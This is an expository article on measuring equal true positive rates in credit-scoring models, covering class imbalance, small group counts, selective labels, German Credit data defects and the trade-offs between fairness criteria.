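# Class imbalance and equal true positive rates in credit classifiers

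## Credit outcomes, true positive rates and how many cases each group has

A credit classifier is a statistical model that sorts borrowers and loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters. Lenders have used these models for several decades, mostly as scorecards built on logistic regression and more recently with other machine learning methods. Because being refused a loan can keep someone from buying a house or starting a business, the law limits a lender's grounds for refusal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act together forbid discrimination by sex, race, age and several other traits. People who share such a trait form a protected group.

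A model that leaves out a protected trait such as sex can still treat groups differently, because income, employment sector and job history together can reveal a person's sex. Researchers therefore compare a model's results across groups. One common measure is the true positive rate (TPR), the proportion of people with the target outcome whom the classifier correctly identifies. A classifier has TPR parity if its TPR is the same in every protected group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this standard as "equal opportunity" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

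Equal true positive rates (TPRs) are hard to achieve and to verify in credit data. Most borrowers repay, so the outcomes are uneven (class imbalance), and the split often differs between groups. When groups default at different rates, a single decision rule tends to produce different TPRs for them, even if the lender has unlimited data. Having too few cases is a separate problem. If a group contains only a few dozen people with the relevant outcome, nobody can measure its TPR precisely or correct it with much confidence. A dataset can have either problem without the other, and counting the outcomes in each group shows which ones it has.

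### Scores, cutoffs and the confusion table

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) describes how credit scoring usually works. A bank uses information such as an applicant's income, assets, existing debts and payment history to estimate the probability that the applicant is a good borrower. This probability is the score, and the bank approves everyone who scores above a fixed cutoff, say 0.8. The paper assumes that the bank leaves the protected trait out of the model, as banking regulation requires, so one score and one cutoff apply to everybody. Such an arrangement is a shared rule. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual repayment rate, so that nine in ten applicants with a score of 0.9 repay.

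To judge the rule, someone has to compare its decisions with what the borrowers went on to do. By convention one of the two outcomes is "positive" and the other "negative". The words carry no praise or blame, any more than they do in a medical test. The comparison then has four possible results. A true positive (TP) is an actual positive that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an actual negative that the classifier wrongly labels positive, and a true negative (TN) is one that it gets right. The confusion table is the table of these four counts, and the standard measures are ratios of its entries:

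- TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive.
- False positive rate, or FPR = FP / (FP + TN), the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels positive.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of cases labelled positive that really are positive.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of the whole group whose actual outcome is positive.

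For two groups a and b, the TPR gap is TPR(a) − TPR(b), and TPR parity means a gap of zero. In the notation of probability, with Y for the actual outcome, Ŷ for the classifier's label and G for the group, parity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).

Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter standard, equalized odds, which asks for equal false positive rates as well.

The denominator of the TPR contains only actual positives, so the number of negatives in a group does not affect it, and unequal base rates do not in themselves rule out TPR parity. A classifier that made no mistakes would have a TPR of 100% in every group, whatever the base rates. Base rates can affect the decisions when an imperfect score is used with a shared cutoff. Parity also does not show that a model is good. In the Taiwanese card data described below, 22.1% of clients default. A model that predicted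 "no default" for all of them would be right 77.9% of the time but would catch no defaulters in any group, so its TPR gap would be zero. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (Gittlin, 2025) gives the same warning about accuracy with a more imbalanced example, in which 99% of records are legitimate.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 200 in group B and, as an experiment, lends to all of them to learn every outcome. It then checks what its usual rule would have decided for each applicant.

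| | Group A, repaid | Group A, defaulted | Group B, repaid | Group B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule approves | 810 | 40 | 136 | 9 |
| Rule refuses | 90 | 60 | 34 | 21 |
| Total in cell | 900 | 100 | 170 | 30 |

Each column is a cell, meaning one combination of group and actual outcome. The totals in the bottom row limit what we can learn about each group. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, describe the same layout as two confusion tables, one per group, with eight counts in all. They point out that some combinations of these counts leave a measure undefined. The TPR, for example, is undefined for a group with no actual positives because its denominator is zero.

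### Repayment or default as the positive outcome

Nothing in the table above fixes which outcome is positive, and the choice changes every measure.

| | Repayment positive, A | Repayment positive, B | Default positive, A | Default positive, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 90% | 85% | 10% | 15% |
| TPR | 90% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| FPR | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 95% | 94% | 40% | 38% |

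If repayment is the positive outcome, there are many positives, and the TPR is the share of creditworthy people whom the lender approves. The rule approves nine in ten of them in group A and eight in ten in group B, so an applicant in group B who would have repaid is twice as likely to be wrongly refused as one in group A. Hardt and his co-authors had this definition in mind when they asked that people who pay back their loans should have an equal chance of getting one.

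If default is the positive class, positives are rare and the TPR is the share of defaulters whom the lender catches. The gap is again ten points, but now group B has the higher rate. The TPR now covers applicants who would not have repaid, so group A's lower rate means that a larger share of future defaulters receive loans in A than in B. It is debatable whether this benefits them, since a default costs the borrower as well as the bank. The creditworthy applicants whom the lender turned away now count towards the false positive rate, which is 10% for A and 20% for B.

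A credit classifier can treat either repayment or default as the positive outcome, and the true positive rate (TPR) under one convention equals one minus the false positive rate (FPR) under the other. A lender with equal TPRs across groups when repayment is positive therefore has equal FPRs when default is positive, but it may not catch defaulters at equal rates across groups. A claim that a credit model has "equal true positive rates" means little unless its author specifies which outcome is positive.

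The choice of positive class also determines which people the TPR is calculated from. With repayment positive, group B's TPR is based on 170 people, so each person changes it by 0.6 points, and closing the ten-point gap would take 17 more approvals. With default positive, it is based on only 30 people, so each changes it by 3.3 points. Three people then account for the whole gap, which could easily be due to chance.

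Published work follows no single convention for which credit outcome is the positive class. Hardt and his co-authors give "default on loan" as an example of the target when they introduce their notation, then switch to "not defaulting on a loan" when they define equal opportunity. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy et al., 2021) treats good credit as positive in one dataset and default as positive in another. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan et al., 2024) tests models on five datasets. The positive class is approval in one, good credit in two, default in one and bad credit in one. Its equal opportunity figures therefore describe wrongful refusals in some datasets and missed defaulters in others, so they are not directly comparable across datasets.

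The labels are also easy to reverse. Giang Thi Thu and her co-authors write that default has the value 0 in the Taiwanese data, but the file's official description, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), gives default the value 1. For the dataset in which bad credit is positive, they report 2.83 positives for each negative. This ratio is probably inverted, since it would make nearly three quarters of the clients bad risks.

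### Cell counts in three sets of credit data

Hardt and his co-authors did not dwell on counting. Where group and outcome are "reasonably well balanced", they reasoned, samples give very accurate estimates of all the quantities involved, so they assumed these quantities known. For their purpose that was a fair simplification. Whether it holds for a particular credit dataset depends on a product of three numbers:

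positives in a group = total cases × the group's share of them × the group's base rate.

A loan file can contain few defaulters from a protected group even when the file's size, the group's share of borrowers and the group's default rate are not extreme. For example, if the group makes up 8% of borrowers in a file of 5,000 loans and 10% of the group defaults, the file contains 40 defaulters from the group.

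Credit datasets vary in size and in what they record. German Credit contains 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany, 700 good and 300 bad, where a good loan is one whose borrower complied with the contract. The Taiwanese card data cover 30,000 credit card clients in October 2005 and record whether each client defaulted on the next month's payment. In the US, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to report individual mortgage applications. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) calls the resulting records the most comprehensive public source on the US mortgage market. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) uses 103,481 of these applications from Chicago.

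The table's German age figures and Taiwanese figures come from group sizes and percentages in the survey by Le Quy and colleagues, and its Chicago figures come from application counts and denial rates in the 2026 audit. The larger counts are therefore rounded.

| Data and group | People or applications | Favourable outcome | Unfavourable outcome | Unfavourable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **German Credit** (good / bad) | | | | |
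| Aged 25 or under | 190 | 110 | 80 | 42.1% |
| Over 25 | 810 | 590 | 220 | 27.2% |
| Coded as women | 310 | 201 | 109 | 35.2% |
| Coded as men | 690 | 499 | 191 | 27.7% |
| **Taiwan cards** (no default / default) | | | | |
| Men | 11,888 | about 9,010 | about 2,880 | 24.2% |
| Women | 18,112 | about 14,340 | about 3,770 | 20.8% |
| **Chicago mortgages** (not denied / denied) | | | | |
| White | 73,799 | about 58,380 | about 15,420 | 20.9% |
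| Black or African American | 16,171 | about 9,930 | about 6,240 | 38.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 691 | about 410 | about 280 | 40.8% |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 171 | about 93 | about 78 | 45.6% |

*Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) gives the full counts for German Credit by sex but swaps the column headings, so the 700 good loans are listed as bad. As a result, the paper concludes that women fare better than men in this dataset, but with the correct headings, men fare better.

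German Credit is only mildly imbalanced for credit data, with three bad loans in ten, but it has just 80 defaulters aged 25 or under. Some of them must be used to build the model, which leaves fewer for measurement. Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, kept 30% of the data for testing, a common proportion. A random split of that size leaves about 24 young defaulters in the test set, and each one shifts the TPR for default by about four points. With repayment as the positive outcome, the same split leaves about 33 young repayers, which is hardly better. Changing which outcome counts as positive helps when the group is large enough and only the outcome is rare, but it does little here because the dataset has only 190 people aged 25 or under.

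The Taiwanese data has thousands of men and thousands of women with each credit outcome, so a TPR gap between the sexes can be measured. Groups based on other traits may be too small for this. Only 377 clients have the marital status "others". If they default at the overall rate, about 83 of them are defaulters, and a test set made from a fifth of the data would include about 17 of those. The education category "others" is even smaller. *fairret* (2023), a paper on training methods that penalise unfairness, drops it because 123 people were too few for a fairness measure to have adequate statistical power.

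Having a hundred thousand mortgage applications does not solve the problem either. The smallest racial group in the Chicago data has about 78 denials, fewer than the young defaulters in a German file one hundredth the size. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports the same problem in another sample of US mortgage data, where 108 American Indian and Alaska Native applicants were too few to estimate even their approval rate accurately enough, though an approval rate is a simpler quantity than a TPR.

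A group can make up a small share of a dataset and still have many cases of each outcome. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) uses 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, of which only 5.2%, or about 4,360, come from Black applicants. Lenders granted a loan in 48.6% of those, so both outcomes have more than 2,000 cases. White applicants got a loan 67.9% of the time, a difference in base rates of nearly 20 points. With this many cases, small counts would explain little of any gap in true positive rates.

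The opposite can happen in a dataset with severe class imbalance. One of the five datasets used by Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, from a lender in Central Asia, has 8,755 customers and 11.58 good credits for every bad one. That is roughly 700 bad credits in total, before they are divided by age, sex or marital status.

### Outcomes that lenders never see

Unlike the invented lender above, which lent to everybody, a real lender ordinarily finds out whether someone repays only if it approves the loan. Credit records are therefore not a random sample of applicants, because earlier decisions determined whose outcomes became known. Hurlin and his co-authors discuss this as "selective labels".

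Suppose the lender in the invented table had refused the 205 people its rule rejects. Its records would then contain 850 borrowers from group A, of whom 40 defaulted, and 145 from group B, of whom 9 defaulted, down from 30 in the full table. The recorded default rate would be 4.7% for group A instead of 10%, and 6.2% for group B instead of 15%, so the difference between the groups would shrink from 5 percentage points to 1.5. Anyone who treated these records as representative of the population would underestimate both the default rates and the difference between them.

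The distortion can also run the other way. If an earlier loan officer had distrusted group B and approved only its 60 safest applicants, and one of them defaulted, the records would show a default rate of 1.7% and group B would look like the safer group. If refusals were unrelated to risk, the recorded default rate would stay roughly right and only the counts would fall. It is hard to tell from the records alone which of these happened, and a group that lenders have often refused is the most exposed to all of them.

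Missing outcomes for rejected applicants distort the TPR most. With repayment as the positive outcome, the lender's rule approved all 810 repayers on file in group A and all 136 in group B, so its measured TPR is 100% in both groups. This hides the real ten-point gap, because the 34 creditworthy people the rule rejected in group B never had a chance to repay. With default as the positive outcome, the rule catches none of the defaulters on file in either group, so the measured gap is again zero. Testing a new model on these records causes a subtler version of the problem, because the test measures how well the model sorts people who had already passed the old rule.

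German Credit and the Taiwanese card data both have this limitation, since everyone in them already had credit. The mortgage records include refused applicants, but their outcome is the lender's decision. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns* uses denial as its outcome, and the Wisconsin paper uses the granting of a loan. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) makes "Loan Denied" the positive label. With that label, the TPR is the share of denied applicants whom the model also denies, so it measures agreement with past lenders and does not directly measure repayment. If those lenders wrongly refused creditworthy Black applicants more often than creditworthy white applicants, a model that copied every refusal would still have a perfect TPR in both groups.

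### What is wrong with German Credit

German Credit is still a standard test dataset. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 558 articles on algorithmic fairness, found it in 35 of them, behind only a census dataset and a criminal justice dataset. The Taiwanese data appeared in 11. The survey recognizes German Credit as a real application of credit scoring at a bank, but lists many defects in the data.

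The loans date from 1973 to 1975. The sample contains only people to whom the bank granted credit, and the compilers heavily oversampled the bad loans. According to Szepannek and Lübke, the original sources give the share of bad credits as around 5%, compared with 30% in the file. Oversampling by outcome does not bias the TPR or FPR of a given rule, because each is calculated within one outcome, but it does bias precision and the base rate. For example, if a rule catches 60% of defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of repayers, 72% of the people it flags in the file are defaulters. At a default rate of 5%, 24% would be.

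The oversampling also inflates the number of bad loans in each group. A sample of 1,000 loans with a 5% default rate would contain 50 bad loans. If people aged 25 or under held the same share of bad loans as they do in the file, they would have about 13 of those 50, compared with 80 in the file.

The version of the data that most researchers downloaded also came with a faulty code table. Szepannek and Lübke count 11 of the 20 predictor variables that needed correction. One had its labels reversed, so a sample with 3.7% foreign workers appeared to have 96.3%. Errors of this kind do not change a model's predictions, because the model uses only the raw codes, not their labels.

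The error in the variable for sex and marital status is worse, because relabelling cannot repair it. One code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, but the old table assigned each code to one sex. According to the corrected documentation, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), "sex cannot be recovered from the variable". The 310 people coded as women in the table above are therefore a mixture of women and single men in unknown proportions, and a TPR gap between them and the other 690 is a difference between two sets of codes rather than between women and men.

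Researchers have kept using the variable. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), published more than six years after the correction, still divides the applicants into men and women by their personal-status codes. Age does not have this defect, since the file gives it in years. Anyone who wants to study a protected group in German Credit is therefore left with the 190 applicants aged 25 or under and their 80 bad loans.

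## How unequal base rates open a gap in true positive rates

If German Credit covered a million borrowers aged 25 or under instead of 190, we could measure their TPR almost exactly, but the gap in TPR between them and older borrowers might remain. Income, debts and payment history do not fully determine who will repay, so even a model trained on unlimited data makes mistakes. When base rates differ, those mistakes can affect one group more than the other.

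### An example with base rates of 30% and 10%

Suppose that 30% of borrowers in one group default and 10% in another, and let default be the positive outcome. The lender summarizes what it knows about each borrower in a score x, which is higher for riskier borrowers. In both groups, x is normally distributed among repayers with a mean of 0 and among defaulters with a mean of 1.5, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The score therefore separates defaulters from repayers equally well in each group, and only the base rate differs.

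Bayes' rule turns x into a probability. If π is the group's base rate and d is the distance between the two means (1.5 here), the log-odds of default are

ln(π/(1 − π)) + d·x − d²/2.

The first term is the group's starting point and the rest is the evidence from x. If the model can infer which group a borrower belongs to, it uses the right π for each. It labels the borrower a defaulter once the probability reaches 50%, which happens at x = d/2 + ln((1 − π)/π)/d. Defaulters' values of x centre on d, so

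TPR = Φ(d/2 − ln((1 − π)/π)/d),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The cutoff is x = 1.31 for the 30% group and x = 2.21 for the 10% group, which gives TPRs of about 57% and 24%. Because so few people in the 10% group default, a defaulter in that group needs a much higher x before the predicted probability of default exceeds 50%.

| Rule | TPR, 30% group | TPR, 10% group | FPR, 30% group | FPR, 10% group | Precision, 30% group | Precision, 10% group |
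|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model infers the group, 50% cutoff | 57% | 24% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 72% | 66% |
| Model cannot infer the group, 50% cutoff | 43% | 43% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 80% | 50% |
| Model infers the group, cutoffs of 50% and 21% | 57% | 57% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 72% | 40% |

If repayment is the positive outcome, the decisions in the first row give TPRs of 90.6% for the 30% group and 98.7% for the other group. The gap shrinks to 8 points and changes direction. The lender wrongly refuses repayers in the 30% group about seven times as often as repayers in the other group.

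In the second row, nothing in the data reveals the group. The model has to use the combined base rate, which is 20% if the groups are the same size, and it applies one cutoff of x = 1.67 to everyone. Defaulters in both groups have the same distribution of x, so 43% of the defaulters in each group lie above the cutoff, and the true positive rates are equal despite the different base rates. A difference in base rates opens a gap when the model can identify group membership, from the trait itself or from proxies such as occupation, or when defaulters in the two groups have different features.

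Equalizing the true positive rates in the second row leaves the model miscalibrated within each group. Among borrowers to whom it assigns exactly a 50% chance of default, 63% of those from the 30% group and 31% of those from the 10% group default.

A lender that knows each borrower's group can also equalize true positive rates by lowering the cutoff for the group with the 10% default rate, from a probability of 50% to about 21%. Per 1,000 borrowers in that group, the lender then catches 34 more defaulters but wrongly flags 73 more repayers. Precision in that group falls to 40%, compared with 72% in the other group.

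A lender can choose a cutoff other than 50%. If a missed default costs four times as much as a wrongful refusal, a cutoff at a 20% probability of default minimizes the expected cost. The TPRs then rise to 87% and 58%, and the gap narrows from 34 points to 28. Changing the cutoff changes the size of the gap, but the 10% group still has the lower TPR as long as the model takes each group's base rate into account.

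### Which criteria conflict

The drop in precision follows from the definitions. In a group with base rate π, a share π × TPR of all members are correctly labelled positives and a share (1 − π) × FPR are wrongly labelled ones. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two. Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017, in a paper on tools that predict reoffending. If two groups have different base rates, no imperfect classifier can give them the same precision, TPR and FPR. Any two of the three can still match. For instance, both groups in the example could have a precision of 72% and a TPR of 57% if the FPR were 9.4% in the 30% group and 2.4% in the 10% group. A score that separates defaulters from repayers by 1.5 standard deviations cannot reach an FPR of 2.4% at that TPR.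 The 10% group would need a separation of about 2.15 standard deviations.

A related theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, concerns scores, before anyone applies a cutoff. It covers three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Actual positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Actual negatives have the same average score in both groups.

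All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the data are close to one of those two cases. The theorem does not rule out TPR parity on its own. In the example, the model that cannot infer the group meets only the second and third conditions, while the model that can infer it meets only the first.

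Arithmetic also determines how much a lender must give up across the three conditions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that, for a score calibrated across the whole population, the three violations, suitably weighted, always add up to the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. With groups of equal size, the group with the 30% default rate in the example makes up 75% of defaulters and 44% of repayers, a difference of 31 points.

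Elzayn and Goldin also derive a version for yes-or-no classifiers, where the total is made up of the gaps in TPR, FPR, precision, and the share of people labelled negative who turn out positive. The model that cannot infer the group has no TPR or FPR gap, so the whole total comes from the other two. In one group, precision is 80% and 20% of the borrowers the model passes as safe default. In the other, the figures are 50% and 6%. Because gaps can be positive or negative and cancel out, a small total does not guarantee small gaps. A more accurate score reliably shrinks the total. When Elzayn and Goldin tried several standard fairness methods on reoffending data, methods that reduced one violation tended to enlarge another.

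### What the group with the lower base rate needs

For TPR parity alone, Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, worked out what has to be true of the group with the lower base rate. She takes repayment as the positive outcome, so this is the group that repays less often. If its TPR is to be at least as high as the other group's, at least one of two things must hold:

- The group's share of approvals is larger than its share of the people who would repay.
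- The lender's decisions are more accurate for the group. Its approved applicants repay at least as often as the other group's, and its refused applicants would have defaulted more often.

The proof uses Bayes' rule, which gives a group's TPR as its precision times its approval rate, divided by its base rate. If the group with the lower base rate gets no more than its share of approvals, its ratio of approval rate to base rate is no higher than the other group's, so only higher precision can make up any difference. These conditions are necessary, but meeting one does not guarantee equal TPRs. Reich shows that equal TPRs and equal FPRs together require the group with the lower base rate to get more than its share of approvals.

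The algebra holds whichever outcome is called positive, and the worked example is consistent with it. When the lender lowers the cutoff for the 10% group, that group supplies 25% of the defaulters but 37% of the people flagged. With a separation of 2.15, it would supply 25% of both, and the extra accuracy would equalise the true positive rates without a lower cutoff. Over-representation among positive predictions gives a group more loans in Reich's setting, but more refusals when default is the positive outcome.

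Reich also explains why real groups seldom look like the second row of the table, where defaulters in one group resemble defaulters in the other. In her model each applicant has an underlying ability to repay, which the lender cannot see, and repays if it is above zero. The score is the best estimate of that ability from financial data. The lender never observes the group, but the data account for the groups' different averages. A best estimate made from incomplete information is always cautious, and here it pulls each group's scores towards that group's own average. For someone with ability a in a group with average μ, the expected score is

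(1 − γ)·μ + γ·a,

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. Suppose the score captures half, and the group averages are 0 and −1. An applicant with an ability of 1 can expect a score of 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second, though both would repay equally well.

Under those values, 50% of the first group and 24% of the second are creditworthy. A strict lender that approves only applicants with scores above 1 approves 29% of the creditworthy applicants in the first group and 9% in the second. A lenient lender that approves everyone above −1 approves 97% and 88%. Each lender uses the same score and cutoff for everyone. Reich attributes the gap to scores being pulled toward each group's average, which gives equally able people different scores. Among applicants with an ability of exactly 1, for example, about 24% of the first group and 8% of the second would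 clear the strict cutoff.

Reich found the same pattern in a US Census Bureau survey. She predicted whether people would report paying their rent, mortgage and utility bills in 2016, using only their assets, debts and income two years earlier. About 93% of people with education beyond high school had paid, compared with 89% of the rest. Although the model did not use education, the less educated group had a lower TPR and a lower FPR at every cutoff. Bill payment stands in for loan repayment here, and it is self-reported, but these gaps appeared even though the base rates differed by only four percentage points.

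She prefers to address the gap by collecting more data on the group that repays less often. Using the survey's much richer questions for the less educated group cut that group's mean squared error from 0.098 to 0.092 and raised its true positive rate at many cutoffs. The extra data helped less at lenient cutoffs, because a more informative score also moves some people below a low cutoff they used to pass.

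### Thinner credit files

In the American mortgage market, VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicts default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested the score by linking credit reports for 50 million people to property records and to a marketing dataset with personal characteristics. For applicants whom lenders had rejected, they looked at later default on other debts, such as car loans. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen repayer. It was 7% to 9% lower for the minority and low-income applicants.

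Using one model for everybody explains little of the gap in predictive performance between majority and minority borrowers. Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and also tried giving groups different weights in training, and neither narrowed the gap much. Minority borrowers' credit files hold less information, which contributes to the gap. Some people have few loans or only a few years of history, and such differences, together with past defaults and the variety of accounts, explained roughly half of it. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Adding more borrowers to the training data would not solve this, because the missing information is about the applicants the lender is trying to assess.

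A noisier score for one group can open a TPR gap even when base rates are equal. In the worked example, the AUC is 0.86, which corresponds to a separation of 1.5 standard deviations. An AUC 8% lower for one group reduces its separation to about 1.13. With base rates of 30% in both groups and a 50% cutoff, that group's TPR is 42%, compared with 57% for the other. If its base rate is 10% instead, its TPR is 8%, compared with 24% at the original AUC.

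Some of the harm to applicants could be large. Blattner and Nelson simulate lenders' decisions and estimate that equally precise scores would roughly halve the disparities in mortgage approval rates. They do not calculate gaps in true positive rates.

### How the mix of groups shapes a shared rule

When a lender fits one model to everybody, the model's decision boundary depends on who is in the training data. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove two lower bounds on the gap in true positive rates between groups. Both bounds apply to the best possible classifier that does not use group membership and has a 50% probability cutoff, so the gap remains even with unlimited data.

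Their first theorem deals with unequal base rates. Let group A have the higher base rate, and compare the real population with one in which extra positives have brought group B up to the same level. For people with features x, the log-odds of being positive are higher in the second population by

ln(1 + (R − 1)·w(x)).

Here R is group A's odds of being positive divided by group B's, and w(x) is group B's share of the positives who have features x. With base rates of 30% and 10%, R is 3.86. The log-odds rise by 1.35 where all nearby positives belong to B, by 0.54 where a quarter do, and not at all where none do. Conversely, the shortage of positives in group B makes the model stricter, most of all towards people who resemble that group's positives.

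From this Ma and colleagues conclude that the TPR gap is at least

K × ln(1 + 4 × (group B's share of the population) × (difference in base rates)).

The bound holds under three main conditions. Group B must make up a larger share of the positives who fall just short of the cutoff than of all positives. That region must contain enough positives. After the balancing, group A's TPR must still be at least as high as group B's. The constant K depends on how far the first two conditions are met, and the paper gives no typical value for it.

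The worked example does not meet the first condition. When the model cannot infer the group, the 10% group makes up a quarter of the defaulters at every value of x, including just below the cutoff. Because the group is not over-represented at any value of x, the theorem does not apply, and the TPR gap is zero. Under a shared rule, different base rates open a gap only if the groups' positives also differ in their features.

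The second theorem concerns group size. Ma and colleagues vary each group's share of the population and keep everything else about the group fixed, including its base rate. Enlarging group B raises the predicted probability for people with features x if, among people with those features, members of B are more likely to be positive than members of A. If members of B are more likely to be positive in this way throughout the region just below the cutoff, and conditions like those of the first theorem hold there, then the TPR gap grows at least in proportion to the amount by which group A's share of the population exceeds one half.

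In lending, where repayment is the positive outcome, a short credit history might predict default among long-term residents but have little predictive value for recent immigrants. A model fitted mostly to residents would then refuse too many immigrants who would have repaid, however many immigrants were in the data. This could happen even if the base rates were identical. If the smaller group has a lower base rate, the second theorem is harder to apply, because members of that group are then less likely to be positive at any given x.

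The conditions are hard to meet, and Ma and colleagues did not check them on credit records. Their real data are about reoffending. They also ran simulations in which they set the imbalance themselves, training a logistic regression on 15 features and testing it on 5,000 cases in each cell.

The researchers varied group size by cutting group B from 3,000 training cases to 60, while keeping the total at 6,000 and the base rate at 50% in both groups. The TPR gap generally widened as group B shrank, but overall performance barely changed, so an average would have hidden the problem. They also combined both kinds of imbalance, with 5,000 cases and a base rate of 40% in group A, and 4,000 cases and a base rate of 25% in group B. The ordinary model's TPR gap was 28 points in this setup. Balancing the four combinations of group and outcome does not necessarily remove such a gap, because it does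 not change the differences in features within each combination.

### Parity when the classifier finds almost nobody

In the simulation with unequal base rates, Ma and colleagues gave each group 3,000 training cases. They kept 1,500 positives in group A and reduced group B's from 1,500 to 30. The TPR gap grew at first, then shrank under the most extreme imbalance because the TPR fell sharply in both groups. Group A's TPR fell even though its own base rate had not changed, because the two groups shared a model and positives had dropped from half of its training data to about a quarter. With only 30 positives left in group B, chance also plays a part at that end of the range.

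The formula from the worked example produces a similar decline without any random variation. Suppose the base rates fall from 30% and 10% to 3% and 1%, so that one is still three times the other. At a 50% cutoff, the TPRs fall from 57% and 24% to 6% and 1%, and the gap falls from 34 points to 5. Judged on the TPR gap alone, the second classifier would look much fairer, even though it misses nearly every positive in both groups.

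A classifier trained on real credit data can miss every defaulter. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Give Me Some Credit, a public file of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom became seriously delinquent within two years. The classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. In its standard form, which counts every error equally, its TPR for default was 0% both for borrowers under 25 and for everyone else. The two rates were equal only because both were zero, as they would be for a model that always predicts repayment.

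When Song and colleagues weighted a missed default four times as heavily as a false alarm, the model caught 36% of defaulters, and its true positive rates differed by 12.7 points between the age groups. The unweighted model had no such gap only because it caught no defaulters in either group.

Base rates alone do not explain the direction of that gap. The study's figures imply that about 10.5% of the borrowers under 25 defaulted, against 6.6% of the others, so on base rates alone the younger group should have had the higher TPR. Instead it had the lower one, roughly 24% against 37%. We can infer which group had the lower rate because the penalty that later closed the gap worked by raising younger borrowers' scores. The model did not use age as an input, but several of its inputs count past late payments, and people under 25 have had less time to build up a record. This is a likely reason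 for their lower TPR, but Song and colleagues did not test it.

Equal true positive rates well above zero can be just as uninformative. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe an imaginary bank where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay their mortgages on time. The bank's classifier accepts 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group, so it does no better than a lottery.

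### Income and missed defaults at LendingClub

*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. It examines 1,344,936 finished loans issued between 2007 and 2018 by LendingClub, an American online lending platform. About 20% ended in default, the positive outcome. The study compares borrowers earning under $50,000, between $50,000 and $100,000, and over $100,000. Its results show what happens when a model loses information that separates two groups. They bear on discrimination law only indirectly, because income is not itself a protected trait and the data include neither race nor sex.

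Boddupalli trained a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, and gave defaults about four times the weight of repaid loans. He then removed income from the inputs, and later also removed the interest rate.

| Model inputs | TPR, low income | TPR, middle income | TPR, high income | Gap, low minus high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.8% | 66.7% | 56.0% | 16.9 points |
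| Without income | 68.8% | 67.5% | 61.4% | 7.5 points |
| Without income or interest rate | 62.8% | 63.7% | 59.2% | 3.6 points |

On held-out loans, the last gap was 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.8). A logistic regression gave a similar result, so the choice of model does not explain the gap.

Boddupalli attributes the pattern to proxies for income. In his account, underwriters offered high earners lower interest rates because they assumed high earners were safe, and the model learned that assumption from the rates. High earners who defaulted had a median rate of 14.49%, against 15.31% for low earners who defaulted. For the high-income defaulters whom the model missed after income was removed, the interest rate lowered the predicted risk more than any other input did. He traces the remaining gap mainly to loan size, which rises with income, and to home ownership.

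Unequal base rates would produce much the same table. If high earners default less often, a model that uses income will label one of them a defaulter only on stronger evidence, as in the first row of the worked example. Removing income and its proxies moves the model towards the second row and narrows the gap. This happens whether the interest rate reflected prejudice or an accurate judgement of risk, so we cannot tell which from the narrowing.

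The default rate in each income bracket would help most, but it can't be calculated from Boddupalli's paper. He reports 89,293 defaults among low earners, 135,197 among middle earners and 44,069 among high earners, without giving the number of loans in each bracket.

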